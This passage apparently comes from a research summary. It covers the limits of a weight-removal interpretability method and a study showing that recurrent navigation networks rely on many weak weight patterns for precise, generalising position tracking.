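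The method takes a lot of computation even for this tiny transformer, and it has to treat the transcoder's errors separately. It also removes weights one at a time, but the effect of removing many together may not be the sum of the separate effects. Both measurements are averages over training text, so a weight that seems useless there may matter on other inputs.

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, found this in a different kind of network. They trained a simulated agent to move along a track at varying speeds and stop in a reward zone. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to keep track of its position. They split the network's recurrent weights into patterns, ordered by strength, and rebuilt the weights from the strongest ones. At familiar speeds, the network earned more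 than 75% of the rewards with five patterns but needed at least 224 to earn over 99%. At half or double those speeds, it needed more than 128 patterns to stop as accurately as the original.

The two strongest patterns track the agent's position, and the weaker ones correct errors in that tracking. When the researchers changed the speed for a single step, the full network's estimate of the agent's position was wrong, then recovered on the next step. With only the two strongest patterns, the estimate did not recover. In tests at half speed, cutting the connections from the weaker patterns to either of the two strongest reduced the reward on uncued trials to zero.

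In a two-dimensional version of the task, a network rebuilt from 64 patterns earned the maximum reward both with and without a cue. But it navigated much less efficiently than the original, especially without a cue, and the reward score alone did not show this.
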